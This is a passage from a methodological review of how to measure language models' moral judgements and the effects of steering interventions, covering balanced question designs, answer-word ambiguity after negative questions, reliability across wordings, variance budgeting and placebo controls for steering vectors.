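The fit separates cases that look alike in the averages. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off had little bias even though it was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which is good evidence of a weak pull (m = −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09). Gemini 3 Flash also had little bias, but it was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that strong opposing pulls from word and position partly cancelled out. Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort was so decisive that its susceptibility is hard to estimate from the data.

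Huang tested the fit by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas. The predicted word component was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position component was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and the old average predicted the position component better than the fit did. The parameters are more useful for detecting saturation than for correcting a single item.

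### Checking the balanced score against free text

If the balanced stance reflects a judgement, it should agree with the model's answer when the prompt offers no answer words. Huang asked the models to state, in their own words, the one course of action they would take, and used two judge models from different families to classify the replies. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite choices to a reply that both classified as clear.

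For each configuration, Huang correlated these choices with the balanced yes/no stance across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, the same as the correlation between the choices and the numerical ratings. This is good evidence that the balanced score ranks the dilemmas correctly, but weaker evidence about absolute levels, because a method that made every action look slightly more acceptable could produce the same correlation.

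### Omission bias and the word "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that this bias was stronger in language models than in people. They also found that the models had a yes-no bias, which their human participants didn't show. Nineteen of Huang's dilemmas come from the study's materials.

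Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, extend the test for omission bias from 13 pairs of scenarios to 218. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is now suffering. In one version, a friend waits for instructions, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that cares only about the outcome should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias:

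| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

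These rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate of two "no" answers was about 30% on those scenarios and about 12% on the ones they left out.

The design reverses the outcome but not the meaning of the answers, since "no" means doing nothing in both versions. Two "no" answers could therefore come from a preference for inaction, a preference for the word "no", or both. Adding questions in which "yes" means doing nothing would separate these explanations:

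| Situation | Question | Answer if the model prefers inaction | Answer if it prefers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting | Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | No | No |
| Friend is waiting | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No |

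The same ambiguity affects attempts to reduce the bias. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning or stating a moral principle before answering lowered the average rate of two "no" answers and raised the rate of two "yes" answers, as a lower threshold for "yes" would. But the share of answer pairs that favoured the same outcome also rose, so a change of threshold is probably not the whole explanation.

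Huang's results show that a bias towards "no" can be large enough to produce many such pairs, but they don't show which explanation applies to these scenarios, because the two studies tested different models. Until someone asks the missing questions, the benchmark's rates are best read as upper estimates of how often a preference for inaction alone produces two "no" answers.

### A minimum balanced design

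Measuring the judgement itself can take as few as two prompts per item, which are the two orders of an A/B question or the two polarities of a yes/no question. In a yes/no pair with a fixed printed order, the pulls of word, verdict and position all favour the same answer both times, so the flip cancels them together. The larger designs show which pull is responsible:

| Question | What the experimenter varies | Prompts per item |
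|---|---|---|
| A/B | Order of the options | 2 |
| A/B, with letter and position separated | Order and letters | 4 |
| Four options | Four rotations | 4 |
| Yes/no | Polarity | 2 |
| Yes/no, with word and position separated | Polarity and printed order | 4 |
| Yes/no by letter, with verdict attachment measured | Polarity, letters and printed order | 8 |
| Omission bias | Default outcome and which answer means inaction | 4 |

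An experimenter can estimate stance, verdict attachment, letter and position from four well-chosen prompts out of the eight, but only if these factors don't interact. In Huang's data for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning off, the average stance over all eight prompts was +0.04. With only four prompts, the estimate would have been −0.07 or +0.16, depending on which four were kept, because the effect of the letters depended on the printed order.

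An intervention can change the biases as well as the judgement, so the experimenter has to run every version with and without the intervention. If each call returns log-probabilities, 100 items take 400 calls in the two-prompt design and 1,600 in the eight-prompt design. Estimating each probability from 200 sampled answers instead raises the 1,600 calls to 320,000.

Extra calls are usually better used on new versions of a question than on repeats of the same version. In Huang's numerical ratings, differences between equivalent versions accounted for about 90% of the variation in a typical configuration, and differences between repeats for about 10%. A reasonable compromise is to run the two-prompt design on every item and the eight-prompt design on a random subset that includes items for which the model's two answers are about equally likely.

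## Checking that a measured judgement is stable

A balanced score can still change when an experimenter repeats the test, rewords the question or interprets the replies by a different rule. Psychologists check questionnaires for similar problems, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adapts two of their measures to language models. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between independent runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between prompts that ask the same thing in different words.

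### Why two measurements disagree

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, distinguish three sources of disagreement:

| Source | Example | Do more samples reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The same prompt gets "yes" on one run and "no" on the next | Yes | Reading log-probabilities, if the model answers at once |
| Effects of form | The model favours the second option or the word "no" | No | Averaging over balanced versions |
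| The rule that turns an answer word into a proposition | "Yes" means "I don't agree", but the experimenter counts it as agreement | No | Reading the whole sentence |

If the rule is wrong, more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

To separate the three, Huang and his co-authors collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Qwen3.8-27B. The material was up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 of them in Korean and French. Most were published vignettes that people had already rated for wrongness. The questions took four forms:

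| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | Was what Finn did wrong? |
| Alternative | Was what Finn did wrong or right? |
| Or-not | Was what Finn did wrong, or not? |
| Negative | Wasn't what Finn did wrong? |

The models had to answer with a free sentence, a sentence opening with a verdict word, a sentence opening with "yes" or "no", or a letter that stood for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did". The researchers also asked each question with the opposite term, the polarity flip described in the previous section.

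Many of the replies were classified twice. A fixed rule classified each reply by its opening word, taking "yes" to affirm the term named in the question. Claude Sonnet 5, as a judge, classified the same reply by the whole sentence, ignoring the opening. Both methods used the same text, so sampling noise and the form of the question can't explain a difference between their results. Native readers agreed with the judge on 95.5% of 400 replies in four languages, and the readers and the judge never reached opposite verdicts when both found a clear one.

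Each model's scores in one language form a profile, with one number between 0 and 1 for each story. Eight models and six languages give 48 profiles for each way of asking and reading. These are the medians across the 48:

| What the researchers compared | Correlation, r | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question: free sentences and letters | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Plain question: opening yes/no and its own sentence | 0.99 | 0.02 |
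| Free sentences: plain and negative questions | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Letters: plain and negative questions | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Opening yes/no: plain and negative questions | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Negative question: opening yes/no and its own sentence | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Negative question: those same sentences and free sentences | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The median correlation was at least 0.90 in all the main comparisons except those that used "yes" or "no" after a negative question. In those comparisons, the sentences that followed the "yes" or "no" still matched the free sentences, so the judgement had stayed much the same and the error came from using a fixed rule to interpret the opening word.

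The opening word and the sentence disagreed in 3.3% of individual replies to plain questions and 31.3% of those to negative ones. When stronger judges re-examined a sample of these conflicts, they sided with the sentence in 93% to 96% of the negative cases but only about half of the plain ones. The original judge's errors therefore account for some of the 3.3% but very little of the 31.3%.

### What "yes" means after a negative question

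Suppose that someone who disagrees with an action hears the question "Do you not agree?" An English speaker can answer "No", meaning "No, I don't", or "Yes", meaning "That's right, I don't". A Japanese speaker who gets a neutral negative question would normally answer *hai* ("yes") to confirm the negative. Linguists call the two systems polarity-based and truth-based:

| Answer to "Do you not agree?" | Polarity-based meaning | Truth-based meaning |
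|---|---|---|
| Yes | I agree | I don't agree |
| No | I don't agree | I agree |

Linguists usually class English as polarity-based and Japanese as truth-based. German and French also have special words, *doch* and *si*, for rejecting a negative.

Choosing a rule for each language would not solve the problem, because the models' answers also depended on how the question was phrased. In English, they followed the polarity-based system in 99% of replies to "Don't you think…?" but in only 22% of replies to questions like "Do you not agree?" When asked "Do you not oppose?" in Japanese, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly gave polarity-based answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly gave truth-based ones.

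A polarity flip doesn't correct this error. If a model answers on the truth-based system, the fixed rule reverses its judgement on "Do you not agree?" and again on "Do you not disagree?", so the average is reversed too. Let s be the true share of replies that express agreement and m the share that follow the polarity-based system. If m is the same for both questions and both verdicts, the measured share is

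ms + (1 − m)(1 − s)

With s = 0.9 and m = 0.22, the experimenter would measure 0.28 and report that the model usually disagrees, when in fact it nearly always agrees. With m = 0.5, every story would score 0.5.

The simplest precaution is to avoid negative questions. If a test needs one, the experimenter can use lettered options that each stand for a full statement, or let the model finish its sentence and read the whole answer. Log-probabilities for "Yes" and "No" don't resolve the ambiguity, because they show which word is more likely but not which claim that word expresses.

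### Preferences that remain

The formats that agreed on the stories still had biases. Converted to percentages, these are the average preferences across the 48 combinations of model and language:

| Preference | Plain question | Range of model averages | Negative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" over "yes" | 61% | 55% to 69% | 54% |
| Second-listed statement over the first | 55% | 51% to 62% | 54% |
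| Statement containing the term in the question | 58% | 52% to 70% | 48% |

An unbiased model would score 50% in every row. In the last row, the model is more likely to choose "I oppose what Elsa did" when asked "Do you oppose what Elsa did?" than when asked whether it supports what she did. Reversing the order of the options doesn't remove this bias, so a question that names one of the two verdicts needs the polarity flip even if the model answers by letter.

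After a plain question, the preference for "no" appeared in all 48 combinations of model and language, but its size depended on the particular combination, so an experimenter can't measure it in English and subtract the result from Japanese answers. After a negative question, the preference reversed in 19 of the 48. This probably reflects the change in what "yes" means more than a new preference for the word.

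### What a high correlation can hide

As the previous section noted, a correlation ignores a uniform shift in the scores. A few clear-cut items can also dominate it. In this constructed example, each score is the share of replies that call an act wrong:

| Story | First test | Second test, all scores higher | Second test, contested stories swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a wallet | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
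| Helping a neighbour | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Lying to spare feelings | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Breaking a minor promise | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Stealing from a friend | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hurting an animal for fun | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with the first test | | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Mean absolute difference | | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Majority verdicts that changed | | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The uniform shift shows up in the mean absolute difference but not in the correlation. But the mean absolute difference is small in the last column, even though both contested verdicts changed, because the judgements of the other four stories stayed the same. An experimenter should therefore report the correlation, the mean absolute difference and the number of changed verdicts, and report the results for the contested items separately.

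Clear-cut items have the same effect in the moral stories. When Huang and colleagues compared each model with itself in another language, using letters, the average correlation was 0.88. It fell to 0.79 within the acceptable stories, 0.70 within the contested ones and 0.43 within the clear violations. Much of the overall correlation arises because every model judges the violations worse than the acceptable acts.

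To find what was distinctive about each model, the researchers subtracted each story's average score across models in the same language, and then each model's own average. They then looked for the closest match to each of the 48 resulting profiles. When models answered with letters, the closest match was the same model in another language for 39 profiles. When they answered in free sentences, this was true for only 15, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

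Their tentative explanation is that free sentences give less graded scores. With free sentences, 81% of story scores were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49% with letters, so free sentences leave less room for small differences between models to show. The comparison doesn't establish this explanation. Some of the gradation in the letter scores also comes from answers that changed with the order or the named term, which may reflect a weak judgement or a strong bias. Letters are probably better for detecting small differences, and free sentences can serve as a check on what the answers mean.

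### How reliable forced choices are

Repeated runs usually agree. In the moral-story study, three free-sentence replies to the same plain question gave conflicting verdicts in 2.5% of cases. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight models choose between pairs of values, such as security and self-direction, at temperature 0. Three to four weeks later, each model made the same choice in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases.

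Lee also tested five versions of each conflict, and all five gave the same choice in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. This is a much stricter test than comparing two runs. If every answer had the same independent chance of departing from the model's usual choice, these figures would imply that any two versions agree about 81% to 87% of the time. That is still below the retest figures, but closer to them than the five-way percentages are. The versions also differed in more than wording, because the model wrote a new story for each one. Lee also reports that a majority of the five versions agreed in every case, but five answers with two options always produce a majority.

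The size of the wording effect depends on what the experimenter changes:

- In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), changing the final punctuation left most models with an average consistency of 0.75 or higher. Reversing the answer options reduced it to as little as 0.19 for Qwen2.5-7B.
- In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording the question significantly shifted choices in 10% of comparisons, while changing the context in which the model was deployed did so in 37%.
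- In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English moved the models' choice rates by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six dilemmas changed sides.

Changing the evaluative terms can affect the results almost as much as changing the model. Huang and colleagues found a median correlation between letter profiles of 0.82 when they changed only the pair of terms, for example from "wrong" and "right" to "oppose" and "support", and 0.72 when they kept the terms and changed the model.

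Some prompts that look like paraphrases are actually different questions. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) offered models the two sides of a dilemma and two alternatives. GPT-4o chose an alternative 40.7% of the time when the instructions mentioned only ethics, and 59.0% when they stressed resolving the conflict. The instructions changed what counted as a good answer, so this difference is not evidence of an unstable judgement.

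In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models which of two films they preferred, and set the pass marks before the analysis. Ten repeats of a pair had to match the majority answer at least 95% of the time on average, and the film rankings from five full runs had to correlate above 0.80. Rankings from three paraphrases, such as "prefer" and "like more", also had to correlate above 0.80. A fourth wording asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience. The researchers expected this wording to give a different ranking, and it did. Such a difference helps to show that agreement between the paraphrases doesn't come from the model ignoring the question.

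Repeats can also show inconsistency that random noise doesn't explain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50. If a model has one ranking plus independent random noise, and it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than such noise allows, even within a single wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

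Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings. Another possible explanation is that the model judges different pairs by different criteria. In either case, repeating each comparison more times would make the average for each pair more precise, but no single ranking would fit all the averages.

### Planning the repeats and paraphrases

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows how to divide a budget between items, wordings and repeats. For one model and one scoring method, a simplified version of his formula for the variance of an average score is

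Var = σ²ᵢ/N + σ²ᵥ/V + σ²ᵢᵥ/(NV) + σ²ᵣ/(NVR)

N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and R the number of repeats of each prompt. The four σ² terms are the variances due to items, to wordings, to wordings that affect some items more than others, and to repeats. Suppose that they are 0.09, 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.04:

| Items | Wordings | Repeats | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
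| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.035 |

Using ten wordings reduces the error far more than repeating one wording ten times, for the same number of queries. An experimenter who tested 1,000 items with one wording and calculated the standard error only from the spread between items would report 0.013, a quarter of the true value. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, standard errors calculated this way were 53% to 70% too small.

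Wording isn't always the largest source, however. In Messing's safety test it accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of judge model for 43.8%. He therefore recommends a small pilot study to find where the variance lies. For a forced-choice test, the steps could be:

1. Choose about 30 items, including contested ones, and write four or five paraphrases before seeing any answers. Keep the criterion, the item text, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same, and add one contrast wording that should change the result.
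2. Run every paraphrase in the balanced versions from the previous section, with at least three repeats. Repeat some calls even at temperature 0 or when reading log-probabilities, since hardware and unannounced model updates can change the output. Check that the service isn't returning a stored copy of its earlier answer.
3. Estimate the four variances and use the formula to plan the full test.
4. Have the model write full sentences for a sample of items, and check that the answer words mean what the scoring rule assumes.

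The spread between wordings includes sampling noise, which the experimenter has to subtract. If a model says "yes" half the time and the experimenter samples five answers per wording, the average for each wording will have a standard deviation of about 0.22 even if wording has no effect. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its simpler estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise and the effect of wording separately, using ten random seeds for the first and 30 prompt variants at temperature 0 for the second. Temperature 0 removes most of the sampling noise, but it can turn a change in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% into a complete reversal. When a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the study marks the sampling spread as undefined, because a model that refuses every time would otherwise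 appear perfectly stable.

The report should give the spread across forms of the question beside the sampling interval. An experimenter might write: "The model endorsed the action in 62% of replies (95% sampling interval 58% to 66%; range across six wordings 44% to 79%)." The sampling interval alone suggests a clear endorsement, but most replies to at least one wording were against the action. The report should also give separate results for each answer format and scoring rule, since an average over a valid rule and an invalid one has no clear meaning.

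## Measuring the effect of an intervention

In a medical trial, a patient can't both take a drug and not take it, so researchers have to compare different patients. With a language model, an experimenter can run the same item twice, once with the intervention and once without. If L is the balanced log-odds of an answer, the effect on item i is

Eᵢ = Lᵢ(with) − Lᵢ(without)

A nonzero effect shows that the intervention changed the output, but almost any large change to a model's activations will do that. The experimenter also has to find out how much an arbitrary disturbance of the same strength would have changed the answer, and whether the answers to unrelated questions changed too.

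### The procedure

For a steering vector, the test could go as follows:

1. Before steering the model, write down the outcome measure, the expected direction of the change and the size that would count as an effect.
2. Fit the vector on one set of items, choose the layer and strength on a second set, and measure the effect on a third.
3. Run every balanced version of each item at strength zero and at several positive and negative strengths.
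4. Run control questions, whose answers should stay the same, at the same strengths.
5. Repeat the test with placebo vectors, which should have no specific effect.
6. Calculate the change for each item, average the changes and resample the items to get an interval.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show why the first two steps are useful. A common steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average activation for texts with some property minus the average for texts without it. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a related direction, adjusted for how much the activations vary within each group, steers better. They chose the best direction on one half of their test items and measured it on the other. They decided in advance that it would count as better only if it beat the mean difference by at least 10%, with an interval that excluded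 zero. For truthfulness, the largest improvement in any of their three models was 9.6%, which would have been easy to call a success without that rule, and they reported that the adjusted direction had failed.

Comparing each item's log-odds with and without the intervention makes the estimate of the effect much more precise. Suppose the log-odds have a standard deviation of 4 across items, but the changes have a standard deviation of only 1. With 100 items, the standard error of the average change is 0.1. If the experimenter steered the model on 100 items and measured the baseline on 100 others, the standard error would be about 0.57.

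The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap. The experimenter draws 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average change. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. All versions of an item have to stay together in each draw, because the versions are not independent. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, resample each question together with all its answers.

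### Flips, probabilities and logits

The experimenter can count the answers that flipped, average the change in probability or average the change in logit difference. Suppose an intervention adds exactly 3 to the log-odds of "yes" for every item:

| Log-odds before and after | P(yes) before | P(yes) after | Change, in percentage points | Does the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | 1.8% | 26.9% | 25.1 | No |
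| −1.5 to 1.5 | 18.2% | 81.8% | 63.5 | Yes |
| 0 to 3 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 45.3 | A tie becomes "yes" |
| 4 to 7 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 1.7 | No |

A small shift in log-odds changes the probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times the shift. This multiplier is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.018 when p is 98.2%. Because of this saturation, described earlier, the same vector looks stronger on hard dilemmas than on easy ones.

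Counting flips is cruder still. In the example, an answer changes from "no" to "yes" only if its log-odds started between −3 and 0.

Sadeghi and Becker met this problem when they steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. They first sampled five answers to each question. An error was uncertain if the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of the five samples, and confident if it did so in at least four. The table shows how much steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers, in percentage points:

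| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random vector | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, mean difference | 5 | 4 | 2 |

A random vector, when strong enough, also changed far more uncertain errors than confident ones, so this pattern does not show that the mean-difference vector acts specifically on uncertainty. Sadeghi and Becker infer that any perturbation can change uncertain answers. The mean difference did, however, produce more "I don't know" answers than a random vector with the same side effect on other text.

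The change in logit difference is usually the best main outcome, but the number of answers that flipped is worth reporting too. Without it, a reader may assume that a large average shift changed some of the answers when it changed none.

### What a logit difference leaves out

A logit difference doesn't show how much probability the two answers hold between them, and an intervention can change that total. In this example, steering makes both "Yes" and "No" much less likely:

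| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Yes" | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Log-probability of "No" | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Logit difference | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Total probability of the two answers | 83% | 0.7% |

The model has almost stopped answering the question, even though the tripled logit difference looks like a stronger "yes". It may be refusing, or the steering may have damaged its ability to write sensible text. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately reveals the problem and shows whether a larger difference comes from a rise in "Yes" or a fall in "No".

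The two answer tokens can also keep most of the probability while the model's writing on other subjects falls apart. To check for this, Sadeghi and Becker measure how much steering changes the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, p₀, and with it, p₁:

K = average over sentences of Σᵥ p₀(v) ln [p₀(v) / p₁(v)]

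The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. K is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. It is only a rough measure of damage, because it covers a single token after each sentence, and because a vector could have little effect on Wikipedia sentences but a large one on moral dilemmas. The experimenter should therefore also read a few full answers written by the steered model.

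### What activation patching shows about the choice of metric

Researchers who use activation patching have compared these measures directly. They copy activations from a run on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", into a run on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three ways to score the result:

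- The change in the probability of "Paris".
- The change in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the score is 4/8, or 0.5.
- The change in KL divergence from the clean run. This covers the whole vocabulary but doesn't show which answer gained.

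Zhang and Nanda tested the measures on GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified the components that complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Most of these components help the model answer "Mary", but two make that answer less likely. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by exchanging names, the logit difference detected both of the latter components, but the probability detected only one.

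Saturation probably explains why the probability metric misses a component that makes the right name less likely. The name is already unlikely in the corrupted run, so the component can lower its probability only slightly. The logit difference has no such lower limit, which is partly why Zhang and Nanda recommend it. The same problem arises when an experimenter steers a model away from an answer it is already unlikely to give.

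The measured effect also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Instead of exchanging names, the experimenter can add random noise to the numbers that represent them. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest patching effect was two to five times higher with noise than with exchanged names. In the test on GPT-2 small, noise also made one component look harmful, although it is known to help. Zhang and Nanda offer tentative evidence that noise produces activations unlike any the model normally encounters, so that its components stop working as usual. A strong steering vector could have the same effect.

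The direction of patching changes the question as well. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows whether they are sufficient to restore an answer, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows whether the originals were necessary. Suppose that an answer depends on components A and B:

| | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
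|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | No change | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer returns | No change |

If disabling a component doesn't change the model's output, that is weak evidence that the component is irrelevant, because other components can take over its role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues that such backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that contributes 3 logits would lower the logit difference by only 0.9.

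### Several strengths in both directions

If a vector pushes a judgement in a particular direction, the effect should grow with its strength and reverse when the experimenter subtracts the vector instead of adding it. Damage to the model should grow with strength in both cases. Averaging the effects E at strengths +α and −α separates the two:

part that reverses with the sign = [E(+α) − E(−α)] / 2

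part that does not = [E(+α) + E(−α)] / 2

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, ran this kind of test on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. They gave it a question and two documents with incompatible answers, for example that Ireland became independent in 1922 and in 1985. Their vector was the mean difference between activations when the model answered from Document 2 and when it answered from Document 1. They tested it on 100 questions, each with the documents in both orders:

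| | Share of answers from Document 2 | Flips towards Document 2 | Flips towards Document 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.5% | | |
| Vector added, strength 3 | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
| Vector subtracted, strength 3 | 32.2% | 1 | 35 |
| Random vector, all strengths | 51.0% to 52.3% | | |

The changes are +23.2 and −19.3 percentage points. About 21 points of the change reverse with the vector's sign and about 2 do not, as we would expect from a vector that controls the choice of document. The baseline was close to 50%, so there was plenty of room for change in both directions.

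The flips alone would have taken the shares to 71.5% and 34.5%. The reported shares are more extreme because they exclude answers that Assefa and Cho couldn't match to exactly one document, and steering evidently produced some of those. An experimenter should report the number of unclassifiable answers at each steering strength, because a change in which answers are excluded can look like a change in preference.

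The interpretation also depends on what "Document 2" refers to. If it means whichever document comes second in the prompt, a vector that favours it in both orders has changed the model's position bias rather than its preference between answers. Assefa and Cho call a related internal score "position-keyed", which suggests this meaning, but their steering results pool the two orders. Separate results for each order would let them distinguish the two effects, as with reversed A/B options.

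With more strengths, the experimenter can fit a line to the results. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, used 11 strengths and a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each item its own baseline:

yᵢ(α) = uᵢ + βα + noise

Here yᵢ(α) is the model's response to item i at strength α, uᵢ is the item's baseline and β is the average effect of one unit of steering. The steering vector was the main axis of variation in a model's activations as it decided whether to support statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". In all eight models tested, steering along this axis also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be.

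The headline result is stronger evidence than the smooth effect on the original statements. Lu and colleagues chose the range of strengths so that average support for the statements rose steadily across it, which guarantees a smooth curve for that task, but they didn't use the headlines to set the range. The headline task also used the answer letters M and N instead of A and B, and a second version used ratings from 0 to 9, so a pull towards the letter A can't explain the result.

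The slopes are harder to interpret. For Qwen2.5-14B, β was 0.734 on the two-option headline questions, where the outcome was a probability. But over 11 evenly spaced strengths from −1 to 1, the slope of a probability can be at most 0.68, which requires a jump from 0% to 100% in the middle. The published slopes are therefore presumably standardised (expressed in standard deviations). They show that the effect was strong and consistent, but not how many percentage points the judgement moved. Reporting the change in log-odds at each strength would avoid the ambiguity.

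The regression also assumes that steering affects every item equally. If some items respond more than others, the interval around β will be too narrow for a claim about new items. One can fix this by letting the slope vary by item as well, replacing β with βᵢ, or by estimating a slope for each item and bootstrapping the items.

### When the average change is misleading

Steering can have large effects that cancel out. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied word pairs with a customary order, such as "men and women". They scored each order by its summed log-probability after a short opening like "The phrase goes:", and converted the difference in scores into a probability. The dataset has 75 concept pairs in each of eight languages. They fitted a vector to how strong the preference is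 in written text, regardless of which order people preferred, and added it to Qwen3-4B at several strengths.

Steering made orders that the model had rarely chosen more likely and orders that it had strongly preferred less likely, so the average change across all orders would have been close to zero. In Turkish, steering also weakened the model's preference for "women and men". In the before-and-after plot of log-odds described earlier, this weakening of preferences would appear as a line with a slope below 1.

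Steering changed the probabilities only slightly in Japanese and Chinese, but many of them were already close to 0 or 1. Suppose steering halves every log-odds. An item that starts at a log-odds of 2 goes from 88% to 73%, while one that starts at 8 goes from 99.97% to 98.2%. The second item's change is barely visible on a chart of probabilities, although its log-odds fell by 4 and the first item's fell by only 1. The small changes in Japanese and Chinese are therefore not good evidence that the vector was weaker in those languages.

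The direction of the effect also calls for caution. A vector for the strength of a preference should sharpen preferences when added and flatten them when subtracted, or the reverse. Yang and colleagues describe flattening at large positive steering strengths across the word pairs, but their "men and women" example shows weaker preferences at negative strengths. General disruption of the model could flatten preferences in both directions. Comparison with a random vector that has the same side effects would help rule this out.

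### Placebo vectors

The simplest placebo is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and token positions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the concept's direction, so it disturbs the model without pushing it much towards the concept. In Assefa and Cho's test, the random vector moved the choice of document by less than a percentage point.

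Random vectors are a weak control if they point in directions the model hardly uses. A stricter control is a vector fitted to shuffled labels. The experimenter keeps the same training texts, randomly reassigns the labels "true" and "false", recalculates the mean difference and scales it to the length of the real vector. The resulting vector points along directions in which real activations vary, but it shouldn't carry the concept. If it has nearly the same effect as the real vector, the labels contributed little to that effect.

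One placebo isn't enough to show how much placebo effects vary. With many of them, the experimenter can calculate how surprising the real effect is:

p = (1 + number of placebos with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of placebos)

With 19 placebos, the smallest possible p is 0.05. With 99, it is 0.01.

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts, and the differences between models are even larger. Sadeghi and Becker scale their vectors to the size of the activations, but the strength they used for Llama and Qwen produced a side effect about 100 times larger in Gemma. They therefore compare vectors at an equal side effect, using a fixed value of K for each model and concept, between 0.0013 and 0.0028.

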